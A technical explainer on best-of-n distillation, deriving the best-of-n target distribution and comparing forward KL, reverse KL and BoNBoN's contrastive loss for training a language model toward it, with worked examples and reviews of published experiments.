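# Divergence objectives for training a language model to match a best-of-n distribution

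## The best-of-n distribution as a training target

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's output without changing the model. For each prompt, the language model generates n candidate responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model that generates the candidates is called the reference policy, written π_ref. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model is usually a network that developers have fitted to human judgements of which of two responses is better. Only the ranking of the responses affects the selection, so doubling every score would not change which response the user sees.

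The drawback of best-of-n sampling is that it takes about n times the computation of writing one response, for every prompt. The alternative is to do the extra computation during training, by fitting a policy π whose single sample has the same distribution as the best of n samples from π_ref. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this best-of-n distillation. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira et al., 2024) uses the same target and says that this reduces computation at inference by a factor of n, to the extent that the trained model comes close to the target.

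Researchers have tried four kinds of loss for training a model to match the best-of-n distribution, written π_BoN. Forward KL amounts to supervised training on the winning responses. Reverse KL amounts to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of a response's quantile as the reward. The Jeffreys mixture is a weighted sum of the two KL directions. A contrastive loss compares the best candidate with the worst.

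The case for the best-of-n target is that it trades off win rate against drift from π_ref almost optimally. Drift is measured by the KL divergence from π_ref, and a model that stays close to π_ref tends to keep its other abilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on a reward model, maximises the expected reward minus λ times this divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the highest win rate against the reference that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point, with the largest shortfall at n = 2.

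*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) establishes that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning are asymptotically equivalent, though under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In its numerical checks, with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the two solutions stayed within 0.01 nats of each other for every n up to 1,000. The agreement is looser with few outcomes. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that both methods had nearly the same trade-off curve in a model with three outcomes, even though the distributions behind the curves could differ a lot. All of these results assume the reward model's ranking is correct. If the ranking is bad, the best-of-n distribution is a bad target, and using a better divergence to match it won't help.

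Best-of-n distillation is also a different task from inference-aware fine-tuning, which *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes. In inference-aware fine-tuning, developers keep best-of-n at inference, so only one of the trained model's n responses needs to be good.

### The probability of each response

For a fixed prompt, let u(y) be the quantile of a response y, which is the probability that a fresh response from π_ref scores no higher than y. Let u⁻(y) be the probability that a fresh response scores strictly lower. Assume that no two responses have the same score. Sessa and colleagues note that ties can be broken by any fixed strict order; u and u⁻ are then defined using that order. Since y is the only response at its rank, u(y) − u⁻(y) = π_ref(y).

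The winner of n independent draws ranks no higher than y exactly when all n draws rank no higher than y, which happens with probability u(y)^n. It ranks strictly below y with probability u⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the winner is y itself:

π_BoN(y) = u(y)^n − u⁻(y)^n

Beirami and colleagues prove the formula this way. The values sum to 1 without a normalizing constant because each response's u⁻ is the u of the response ranked just below it, which makes adjacent terms cancel in the sum.

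If three possible responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in rising order of reward, their quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For n = 4, the fourth powers of these quantiles are 0.0625, 0.4096 and 1, so the target probabilities are 0.0625, 0.3471 and 0.5904. The worst response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0625 because best-of-n selects it only when all four draws produce it.

Sessa and colleagues reach an equivalent formula by counting differently. They split the event "y wins" according to the position i at which y first appears among the draws. The i − 1 draws before it must rank strictly lower, and the n − i draws after it must rank no higher. Adding up the n cases and pulling out a common factor gives

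π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · u(y)^(n−1) · [1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)], where q = u⁻(y)/u(y)

The factor u^(n−1) shrinks the reference policy's probabilities for low-ranked responses exponentially in n. The sum in brackets corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once and is always between 1 and n. In the example, it equals 1 for the worst response, 2.26 for the middle one and 2.95 for the best.

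When a single response is very unlikely compared with its own quantile, u⁻ and u are almost equal and the sum is close to n. That gives the continuous approximation, which most of the work on training losses uses:

π_BoN(y) ≈ n · u(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y)

The formula is exact if the rewards under π_ref have a continuous distribution. It is useless in the three-response example, where it gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.61 and 0.80, which add up to 1.66 instead of 1. Language models are usually much closer to the continuous case, because any particular reply of a few hundred words has a tiny probability. The formula still overestimates the worst response's probability by a factor of n, but that response has almost no probability under the target. The error can be more serious for short factual answers, because one string can have a large share of the probability.

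### Win rate and distance from the reference

In the continuous case, the quantile of a reference response is uniform between 0 and 1 for any prompt and reward model, so the quantile u of a best-of-n response has density n·u^(n−1). Gui and colleagues derive two summary figures from this density, each with a one-line integral.

The win rate is the probability that a policy's response scores higher than a reference response to the same prompt. A response at quantile u wins with probability u, so the win rate of best-of-n is the integral of u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). The same result follows without calculus. Best-of-n and its opponent together use n + 1 responses drawn from π_ref, n for best-of-n and one for the opponent. Each is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1).

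With discrete responses, the best-of-n policy and the reference model can produce the same text, so the win rate depends on how ties are counted. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that n/(n+1) is then an upper bound. For the example with n = 4, the continuous formula gives 0.8. The true win rate is 0.77 if a tie counts as half a win, 0.65 if it counts as a loss, and 0.90 if it counts as a win.

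For the distance from the reference, the ratio of the target's density to π_ref is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over samples from the target:

KL(π_BoN || π_ref) = log n + (n−1) · E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n

since the average of log u under the density n·u^(n−1) is −1/n. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats and a win rate of 0.80; at n = 16, 1.84 nats and 0.94; at n = 64, 3.17 nats and 0.98. Beyond small n, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats of drift and buys less and less win rate.

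Beirami and colleagues show that this KL formula, which many papers have used as an equality for language models, is only an upper bound when responses are discrete. Each response corresponds to an interval of quantiles whose width is its reference probability. The continuous density n·u^(n−1) rises across the interval, but a response has just one probability, so its ratio of target to reference probability is the average of the density over the interval. Because x·log x is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing a varying ratio with its average can only lower the divergence. Gui and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. In the three-response example, the true divergence is 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

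The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be negligible or large. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. They also consider a case with two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit and already gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. They also tested a few hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For questions with little room for variety, such as the capital of France, the formula was loose even at n of about 20. Published trade-off curves that use the formula therefore overstate best-of-n's drift and make it look worse than it is.

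### Forward and reverse KL

To train a policy toward π_BoN one needs a measure of how far apart the two are. The KL divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p, written KL(p || q), is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over samples y from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to apply it here:

- Forward KL: KL(π_BoN || π), the average of log π_BoN(y) − log π(y) over samples from the best-of-n distribution.
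- Reverse KL: KL(π || π_BoN), the average of log π(y) − log π_BoN(y) over samples from the policy. Sessa and colleagues and Amini and colleagues call it backward KL.

The errors that a KL divergence penalises most depend on which distribution supplies the samples. Forward KL becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to responses the target produces fairly often, so minimising it tends to put probability wherever the target has some, which is called mode covering. Reverse KL becomes large when the policy often produces responses the target almost never does. Responses the policy never produces add nothing to the average, so minimising reverse KL can concentrate the policy on the responses to which the target assigns high probability and leave others out, which is called mode seeking.

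Few training targets are practical for both forward and reverse KL. A collection of human-written answers supplies samples from a target distribution, but we can't calculate the probability of a given answer under it, so only forward KL is practical. RLHF has the opposite problem. Its ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), where r is the reward, and the normalizing constant is an average over all possible responses to the prompt. This constant doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so training with reverse KL can ignore it. Forward KL requires samples from the ideal policy, and there is no efficient general way to draw exact ones.

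Best-of-n has neither problem. Drawing n responses from π_ref and keeping the winner gives an exact sample from the target. The target's density is also available, in the continuous approximation, as

log π_BoN(y) = log π_ref(y) + (n−1) · log u(y) + log n

The normalising constant is n for every prompt and reward model. Because π_ref and π are language models, a developer can compute the probability of any text under either one. The only unknown is u(y), which the developer can estimate from a batch of reference responses, although the power n − 1 magnifies the errors. The developer can therefore train on either direction of the divergence, or on both, and can measure both during training whichever the loss contains. Sessa and colleagues did this in summarisation experiments, using 32 reference samples per prompt for the estimates.

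Training on forward KL requires the winning samples but not the value of u, because the target's log-probability does not depend on the policy. Training on reverse KL requires u for each response the policy generates, but no samples from the target.

### Why the choice of divergence matters at all

Both KL directions, any weighted sum of them, and any other proper divergence are zero when π = π_BoN and positive everywhere else. If the policy can represent the target exactly and training finds the true minimum, minimizing any of these losses therefore gives the same policy. The choice between them would affect only how long training takes.

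Gui and colleagues present the best-of-n policy as the minimiser of both the supervised loss and the contrastive loss, given unlimited data. The argument above covers only the supervised loss. The contrastive loss needs a separate argument because it is not a divergence between two distributions.

Any lasting difference between the divergences has to come from a departure from the ideal case. One such departure is a model too limited to match the target exactly, though whether a large language model is that limited is less obvious than it looks. Matching the target is difficult because the reward model ranks whole responses, while the policy has to choose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Dai and Du write out the token probabilities of a reward-weighted target. Applied to best-of-n, their formula gives the next token a target probability equal to its reference probability times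 W(after the token)/W(before it), where W is the average of u^(n−1) over the ways π_ref might complete the text so far. To match the target exactly, the policy must predict at every token how highly the finished response is likely to rank. Nobody can calculate W exactly for real text, so the network has to learn an approximation, with one set of weights for all prompts.

Finite samples also matter, because supervised training with n = 16 needs sixteen generated responses per example, and reverse KL relies on an estimate of u. In practice, optimisation also stops early, and losses with the same optimum can approach it differently, so they can produce different models.

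Under any of these conditions, the policy only approximates the target, and the divergence determines which approximations count as good. In the example with three responses, a limited model might be able to reach only policy A or policy B.

| | Reference | Target, n = 4 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Middle response | 0.30 | 0.3471 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
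| Best response | 0.20 | 0.5904 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.560 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.072 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.779 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.092 |
| Win rate, draws as half | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

By forward KL, B is the better fit, at 0.072 nats against 0.101. By reverse KL it is A, at 0.073 against 0.092. Most of the reversal comes from the worst response. Policy A gives it less than a sixth of the probability it has under the target. Forward KL weights the logarithm of that ratio by the target's 0.0625, which adds 0.115 nats; reverse KL weights it by A's own 0.01, so the omission hardly registers. Policy B gives the same response nearly three times its target probability. In reverse KL that excess has a weight of 0.18 and adds 0.190 nats, while in forward KL it has a weight of only 0.0625 and even lowers the total slightly.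 (Single terms can be negative. Only the sum over all responses has to be positive.)

Neither policy in the last two rows matches the best-of-4 target. Policy A beats the reference more often than best-of-4 does, but it also drifts further from the reference, by 0.90 nats rather than 0.56. Policy B has a lower win rate and less drift than the target. Which policy is preferable depends on how much the developer trusts the reward model and cares about keeping the rarer responses.

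## Forward KL: supervised training on the selected samples

The simplest way to train towards the best-of-n distribution is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses selected by best-of-n sampling. A developer runs best-of-n sampling once for each training prompt and keeps only the winning response. At each position in that response, training raises the log-probability of the next token. These log-probabilities sum to log π(y), the log-probability of the whole response. Gui and colleagues call the method SFT-BoN, and Amini and colleagues call it BoN-SFT.

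All the sampling and scoring happens before training starts, so the training run needs neither the reward model nor π_ref. The data are off-policy because they come from π_ref, even as the policy changes during training. A developer can therefore reuse the same selected samples for several epochs.

### The loss and its gradient

Forward KL splits into two averages over samples y from the target:

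KL(π_BoN || π) = E[log π_BoN(y)] − E[log π(y)]

The first average is minus the target's entropy, which is a constant during training. Minimising forward KL is therefore the same as maximising the average log-probability of the winners, and the gradient is

∇KL(π_BoN || π) = −E[∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from π_BoN

*Distill Where You Fail* (2026), a paper on training a student model from a teacher, derives the same gradient for any teacher. It is a policy gradient, as used in reinforcement learning, except that the samples come from the teacher and every token gets the same credit of +1. Best-of-n training therefore gives a response that scored barely above the other seven samples the same weight as one that scored far above them. Within a response, the opening pleasantries get the same weight as the sentence that earned the high score.

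Because the loss drops the entropy, it doesn't fall to zero. In the earlier example with three responses and n = 4, it starts at 1.41 nats when the policy equals the reference and ends at 0.85 when the policy matches the target. For a real language model, nobody knows the minimum loss in advance, so the training loss alone can't show how far the policy still is from the target.

Each response adds −π_BoN(y) · log π(y) to the loss, which grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. If the policy in the example starts at the target, then cuts the worst response's probability from 0.0625 to one in a million and shares the freed probability between the other two in proportion, forward KL rises from 0 to 0.63 nats. This is more than the untrained reference's 0.56 nats, even though the only change is that the policy now almost never produces its worst response.

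Forward KL penalizes the opposite error only lightly. Suppose the policy gives a tenth of its probability to a fourth response that the target never produces, and keeps the other three in their target proportions. Forward KL is then only −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, however badly the reward model would rank that response. Because of this mode-covering tendency, a policy can have a fairly low forward KL and still produce many poor answers.

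### Earlier practice

Developers trained models on selected samples before anyone described the method as matching a best-of-n distribution. Two well-known examples from 2023 are RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), by Dong and colleagues, and the rejection-sampling stage of Meta's Llama 2. Amini and colleagues describe both as iterative supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs.

Training in several rounds changes the target, because each round usually draws its candidates from the latest policy instead of the original π_ref. If two rounds with n = 8 each matched their target perfectly, the result would be the best-of-64 distribution of π_ref. A good result from several rounds therefore doesn't show that one round on a fixed set of winners would work.

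"Rejection sampling" now also refers to training on every correct completion instead of only the best of n. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) studied this kind of fine-tuning on problems with a checkable answer, where a program marks each completion right or wrong. The target is then π_ref restricted to correct completions. With a pass-or-fail reward and random tie-breaking, best-of-n approaches the same distribution as n grows, because the chance that all n candidates fail goes to zero.

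The two methods still weight prompts differently, because best-of-n selection keeps one example per prompt, while keeping every correct completion takes most examples from the easy prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training samples.

Some developers take the candidates from another model. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a teacher model writes K explanations for each user's next choice. A scoring model measures how much each explanation raises the log-probability of the item the user chose. The student trains on the highest-scoring explanation, and the method discards candidates that don't improve on a prediction from the user's history alone. The target is the teacher's best-of-K distribution, so the student has to learn the teacher's style as well as the selection.

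### The cost of each example

Each training example requires n generations, and n − 1 of them go unused. Gui and colleagues had 14,764 prompts in their summarisation data, so n = 8 requires about 118,000 summaries. Amini and colleagues used 5,000 prompts and values of n up to 600. At n = 600, this procedure would require three million reviews. Sessa and colleagues call sampling from the target prohibitive for large n. However, the developer only has to generate the samples once.

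A developer who draws 16 responses and wants to train towards best-of-8 can avoid some of the waste by averaging over the winners of all 12,870 possible groups of eight. This gives the top response a weight of 0.50, the second 0.27 and the third 0.13. The expected gradient is unchanged, and it is no noisier than splitting the 16 into two groups of eight and keeping both winners. Gui and colleagues and Amini and colleagues used only the winner in their supervised runs.

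### A weak signal

A more serious problem is how little a winner differs from an ordinary response. At n = 8 the target is only 1.20 nats from the reference over the whole response, or 0.012 nats per token if the response has 100 tokens. If the model's average loss is 1.5 nats per token, that difference is less than 1% of the loss. Nearly everything in a winning response, including most of its incidental word choices, is something π_ref might have generated anyway.

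At the start of training, the policy equals π_ref, and the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own samples is zero. A single sample's gradient is not zero, because it raises the probability of the particular words in that sample. Training on winners instead of random samples moves the average slightly away from zero. This small shift is the training signal, and the variation between samples, which remains large, is noise.

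A statistical bound gives a rough idea of how many winners it takes for the signal in the averaged gradient to match the noise. Suppose the gradients of reference samples vary in d independent directions, each measured in units of its own standard deviation. The noise in one gradient then has a squared length of about d. The total squared length of the signal is at most the variance of the ratio n·u^(n−1) over reference samples, which is (n−1)²/(2n−1), or 3.3 at n = 8. Averaging m gradients divides the squared noise by m, so m must reach at least about d/3.3 before the signal equals the noise. With 100,000 directions, that takes at least 30,000 winners. How many directions matter in a real language model remains open here, because neither Gui and colleagues nor Amini and colleagues measured the noise in their gradients.

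Raising n strengthens the signal but doesn't make sampling more efficient. At n = 64 the bound is 31, almost ten times its value at n = 8, but each example takes eight times as many generations.

Policy-gradient training is also noisy. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), a speech-recognition paper, uses RAFT instead of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, because the supervised gradient on the best of 16 candidate transcripts has substantially lower variance. The supervised gradient can still be noisy compared with a shift of 1.2 nats.

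Extra epochs reuse the same winners, so they don't average the noise away, and the policy starts to learn the winners' accidental features. In classical statistics, a maximum-likelihood fit of d parameters to m examples ends up about d/(2m) nats from the true distribution. With 5,000 winners, this error exceeds 1.2 nats once d is above 12,000. The number is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes many more examples than parameters, and a language model is far from meeting that condition. But it suggests that long training on few winners moves the policy away from π_ref in directions unrelated to reward.

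If the signal is weak, a short or gentle training run might therefore barely improve on the reference model, and a long or aggressive one might move the model far from the reference relative to the reward it gains.

### One model that barely improved and one that moved too far

The two papers that tested the supervised loss against other ways of matching best-of-n each report one of these disappointments.

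| | Gui and colleagues | Amini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-2.8b | GPT-2 |
| Task | Dialogue and summaries | Positive film reviews |
| Training prompts | 106,754 dialogues; 14,764 posts | 5,000 review openings |
| n | 8 | 10 to 600 |
| Target's KL from the reference (formula, nats) | 1.20 | 1.40 to 5.40 |
| Target's win rate | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.998 |
| Outcome | Marginal improvement | Too much drift for the reward |

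Gui and colleagues started from a Pythia model that they had already fine-tuned on human-preferred answers. They used the same reward model to rank the training samples and judge the results, so a policy that matched the best-of-n distribution would have beaten the reference in 89% of comparisons. But they saw "only marginal improvement over the reference model" and called supervised training on the selected samples data inefficient.

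Amini and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. They trained models with the supervised loss at 16 values of n, using two random seeds for each. These models diverged further from the reference model than those trained with the other methods, and they did not achieve a good trade-off between reward and KL.

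These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a single model could have both faults. Gui and colleagues described the gain in win rate, and Amini and colleagues described the drift that came with the reward.

The difference in n explains part of the contrast. At n = 10 the two targets are about equally far from the reference, but at n = 600 the target is 5.4 nats away. A policy that matched it would have to move that far, and would also win 99.8% of its comparisons. Best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence at every n, so a policy with a poor trade-off must have failed to match its target, and a large n doesn't explain that failure.

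The choice of reward complicates this a little because the classifier's probability can't exceed 1. Once nearly every selected sample scores close to 1, a larger n increases drift but barely raises the average reward. Best-of-n sampling has the same limit, but it still outperformed every trained model in the same experiment.

Training length and learning rate are more plausible explanations. Gui and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a checkpoint at 20,000 steps for the models they compare, without naming the supervised run separately. If that run used the same settings, its training may have ended too early. That learning rate is common for contrastive losses, which made up most of their comparison, but supervised fine-tuning usually uses a higher one. The lowest rate Chaudhry tried for supervised training was 10⁻⁵, twenty times higher, although he was training a LoRA adapter,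 a small add-on to the network that generally tolerates higher rates than the full set of weights.

Overfitting is the most obvious possible explanation for the GPT-2 results, because there were only 5,000 selected samples to train on. But Amini and colleagues don't report the learning rate or number of epochs for this loss, so we can't check.

Undertraining in one case and overfitting in the other would fit everything the two papers report, but neither paper tested this explanation. One could test it with little compute by fixing n and recording both the win rate and the KL from the reference throughout training, at several learning rates. If the explanation is right, the win rate should level off while the KL keeps growing. Sessa and colleagues tracked a forward-only run at n = 8 during training, and it lagged behind their other losses in reward quantile, but one run can't separate the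 effect of the loss from that of its settings.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A comparison on a much larger model looks more like the result of Gui and colleagues. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B for a mental health chatbot. They took low-scoring turns from real conversations, generated alternatives, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Supervised training on the higher-scoring candidate in each pair raised the predicted user return rate by 0.64 percentage points. Best-of-8 sampling raised it by 2.39 points, and DPO, a contrastive loss trained on the same pairs, raised it by 5.66.

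The supervised model also behaved much like the original. Of the eleven kinds of user behaviour tracked, only disengagement changed by more than one point, and it increased. This is more consistent with a policy that barely changed than with one that drifted.

These numbers come from simulated conversations and a learned predictor of retention. Zhu and colleagues trust the predictor's rankings but not the sizes of the differences it predicts. Best-of-8 is only a reference point, because the training pairs came from selected turns. The learning rate may again be a confounder, because the supervised and contrastive runs used the same rate and number of epochs, which may have suited one loss better than the other.

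Chaudhry removed much of that doubt by tuning the supervised method but not the baseline. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a synthetic counting task. For each set of prompts, he swept the supervised method over three learning rates and three training lengths, from two to eight epochs. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sample's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt.

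After one round of supervised training, greedy accuracy (measured with the model always picking the most likely next token) was between 65.9% and 69.6%, compared with 67.3% for the untrained model. GRPO reached 74.3% to 78.8%. Even with tuning, the supervised method therefore scored below GRPO here, though it had little data to learn from, with at most 100 training prompts.

Distribution matching concerns random samples, so accuracy on those is a better measure than greedy accuracy. The supervised method did better on this measure, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. Better formatting could account for the whole gain, because a control run that rewarded the model only for stating an explicit answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Accuracy also remained far below the target. On a subset of 100 test problems, the untrained model found a correct answer within 64 attempts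 98% of the time, so selection with a perfect checker would reach that accuracy.

Fresh samples helped somewhat. On one set of prompts, Chaudhry ran three rounds of training, drawing new completions from the latest policy before the second and third. Greedy accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with a single round, which closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap to GRPO. The gain is uncertain because re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also took more training steps, which could account for some of the gain.

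Supervised training did better in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025), which, according to Chaudhry, found RAFT competitive with GRPO when RAFT kept only positively rewarded samples. This version of RAFT sampled from the current policy at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems. More data and fresher samples should both help if noise is the main obstacle, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each contributed. Chaudhry did not test a version that resamples at every step.

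## Contrastive training on the best and worst samples

Supervised training on best-of-8 winners discards seven of every eight samples. Gui and colleagues proposed BoNBoN, which also uses the worst one. For each training prompt, a developer draws n responses from π_ref, ranks them with the reward model, and keeps the best and worst. The loss is a weighted sum of the supervised loss on the best response and a contrastive term, which compares how far the policy has raised the probability of the best response with how far it has raised that of the worst.

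All sampling and scoring still happen before training starts. The only addition is the log-probability of each stored response under π_ref, which a developer can compute once.

### The average gap between best and worst

Let h(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y), the log-ratio of a response. It is positive if the policy produces y more often than the reference does. Under the continuous approximation, the best-of-n policy has h(y) = log n + (n−1) · log u(y). Subtracting the worst response's log-ratio from the best one's cancels log n and leaves

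h(best) − h(worst) = (n−1) · [log u(best) − log u(worst)]

The average of this gap has a simple form. The quantile of a reference sample is uniform between 0 and 1, so −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that doesn't age. The best of n samples has the smallest −log u, so it corresponds to the first of n bulbs to fail, and the worst corresponds to the last. After the first failure, n − 1 bulbs are still burning, and the next failure takes 1/(n−1) on average. The one after that takes 1/(n−2), and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. Adding these times and multiplying by n − 1 gives the theorem of Gui and colleagues, which they prove with integrals:

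average gap = (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

The log ratio of a sample's probability under the best-of-n distribution to its probability under the base model is higher for the best of n samples than for the worst. For every prompt and every reward model, the expected gap is 1 nat at n = 2, 5.5 at n = 4, 18.15 at n = 8 and 49.8 at n = 16.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the worst sample. At n = 8, the best-of-n policy raises the best sample's log-probability by 1.2 nats on average and lowers the worst sample's by 16.9.

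### A squared loss with a fixed target

Gui and colleagues use the average gap, written T here, as the target of a squared loss:

contrastive loss = average of [h(best) − h(worst) − T]²

The form comes from IPO (identity preference optimisation), a loss for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO can under-regularise and produce a policy that always gives the same response, while IPO's squared term discourages the log-ratios from straying too far from the reference.

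In ordinary IPO the target gap is 1/(2λ), where λ is a regularisation strength that the developer has to choose. BoNBoN sets 1/(2λ) equal to T, which fixes λ (at 0.0275 for n = 8), so the developer doesn't have to tune it. The developer still has to choose the weight between the two terms and the value of n, which now controls how far the policy moves.

A policy can have zero contrastive loss on a pair and still give the worse response a higher probability than the better one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens with IPO when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one by more than the target gap. With whole responses this happens easily, because a bad reply of ten words can be far more probable than any particular good reply of a hundred. This isn't a fault when the goal is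 to match best-of-n, because the exact best-of-n policy spreads its probability over a great many good long replies and can have the same ordering.

### Best-of-n does not minimise the contrastive term

The theorem shows that the best-of-n policy has the right gap on average. This doesn't establish Gui and colleagues' claim that, with unlimited data, the policy minimises the contrastive term as well as the supervised one, because a squared loss also penalises variation around the average. Under best-of-n, the gap varies a lot. At n = 8, a pair at quantiles 0.9 and 0.1 has a gap of 15.4 nats, while a pair at 0.99 and 0.5 has a gap of 4.8. The standard deviation over all pairs is 8.6 nats, so the best-of-8 policy has a contrastive loss of about 74.

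No policy can bring every gap to T. If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so the three can't all equal T. But a policy's gaps can vary less than best-of-n's if their average is slightly off T.

For n = 2 one can find the minimiser by hand. The best and worst of two samples are just two independent draws from π_ref, sorted, and T = 1. Take a response at quantile u and pair it with a random opponent. With probability u it is the better of the two, and the target for its log-ratio minus the opponent's is +1. With probability 1 − u it is the worse, and the target is −1. Setting the derivative of the squared loss to zero makes h(u), minus the average of h, equal to the average target:

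h(u) = u − (1 − u) + constant = 2u + constant

The minimiser is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp(2u). The best-of-2 density is 2u · π_ref, which is a different distribution.

General results on IPO agree with this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) rewrites the loss as a regression of the gap in log-ratios on the difference between the two responses' win probabilities, divided by λ. A response's win probability against the reference is u, and T = 1 means λ = 1/2, so the regression gives 2u again. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* derives IPO from a different objective, the win probability minus λ times the KL divergence from π_ref, which π_ref · exp(2u) also maximises when λ = 1/2. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats IPO's minimiser as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and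 the reference policy.

The result also fits a theorem by Gui and colleagues, which shows that the policies with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence have the form π_ref · exp(c·u). At n = 2, the policy with c = 2 minimises the contrastive term. Their formulas give it a win rate of 0.657 and a KL divergence of 0.152 nats, compared with 0.667 and 0.193 for best-of-2, so the practical difference is small.

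The loss values make the problem clearer. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) splits the IPO loss into a term that separates the preferred response from the rejected one and a term that, for pairs drawn from π_ref, is twice the variance of the log-ratio. At n = 2 the loss is then

1 − 2 · (average gap) + 2 · (variance of h under π_ref)

For the untrained reference, the average gap and the variance are both 0, so the loss is 1. For best-of-2 both are 1, so the loss is again 1. For π_ref · exp(2u) they are 2/3 and 1/3, and the loss is 1/3. By this measure, a policy that matches best-of-2 exactly is no better than one that has had no training. (If the best and worst responses came from separate batches, which the paper's notation allows, best-of-2 would have a loss of 1.5 and do worse than the reference.)

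At n = 8 the mismatch is larger. The best of eight samples is above the median 255 times out of 256, and the worst is below it just as often. A policy could lower the log-probability of every response in the bottom half by 18.15 nats relative to the top half and otherwise keep the reference's proportions. Its gap would be exactly T unless all eight samples fell in the same half, which has a probability of 2/256. Its contrastive loss would be about 2.6, compared with 74 for best-of-8, even though it doesn't distinguish an excellent response from one just above the median.

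The true minimiser smooths out this step. Solving the same derivative condition numerically for n = 8 gives a policy that almost never produces responses from the bottom half and only weakly favours better responses within the top third.

| | Contrastive loss | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2: reference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| n = 2: best-of-2 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.193 |
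| n = 2: minimiser | 0.33 | 0.657 | 0.152 |
| n = 8: reference | 329 | 0.50 | 0 |
| n = 8: best-of-8 | 74 | 0.889 | 1.20 |
| n = 8: step at the median | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| n = 8: minimiser | about 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The n = 8 minimiser also has a worse trade-off between win rate and drift. A policy with a density of the best-of-n form and the same drift of 0.88 nats would win about three percentage points more often.

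One could repair the loss by giving each pair its own target, (n−1) · [log u(best) − log u(worst)]. The loss would then be zero at the best-of-n policy. This requires estimating both quantiles, and the worst response's quantile is hard to estimate well enough because the logarithm magnifies errors near u = 0.

### What the supervised term adds

BoNBoN's full loss is α times the supervised loss plus (1 − α) times the contrastive loss. At the best-of-n policy, the supervised term has zero gradient but the contrastive term does not, so the best-of-n policy does not minimize the full loss for any α below 1. The supervised term pulls the policy toward best-of-n, and α determines how strongly.

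Gui and colleagues set α = 0.005 in their main experiments so that the two terms would contribute about equally, but the formula as printed appears to make them very unequal. At n = 8 the contrastive loss starts at 329. If a response has 100 tokens and the model's average loss is 1.5 nats per token, the supervised loss is 150. The weighted contributions are then 328 and 0.75. They would be nearly equal, at about 1.6 and 1.5, if the weights were swapped and the supervised loss were averaged over tokens. The implementation may do this, but that is a guess, so anyone reimplementing the method should check their released code before copying the value of α.

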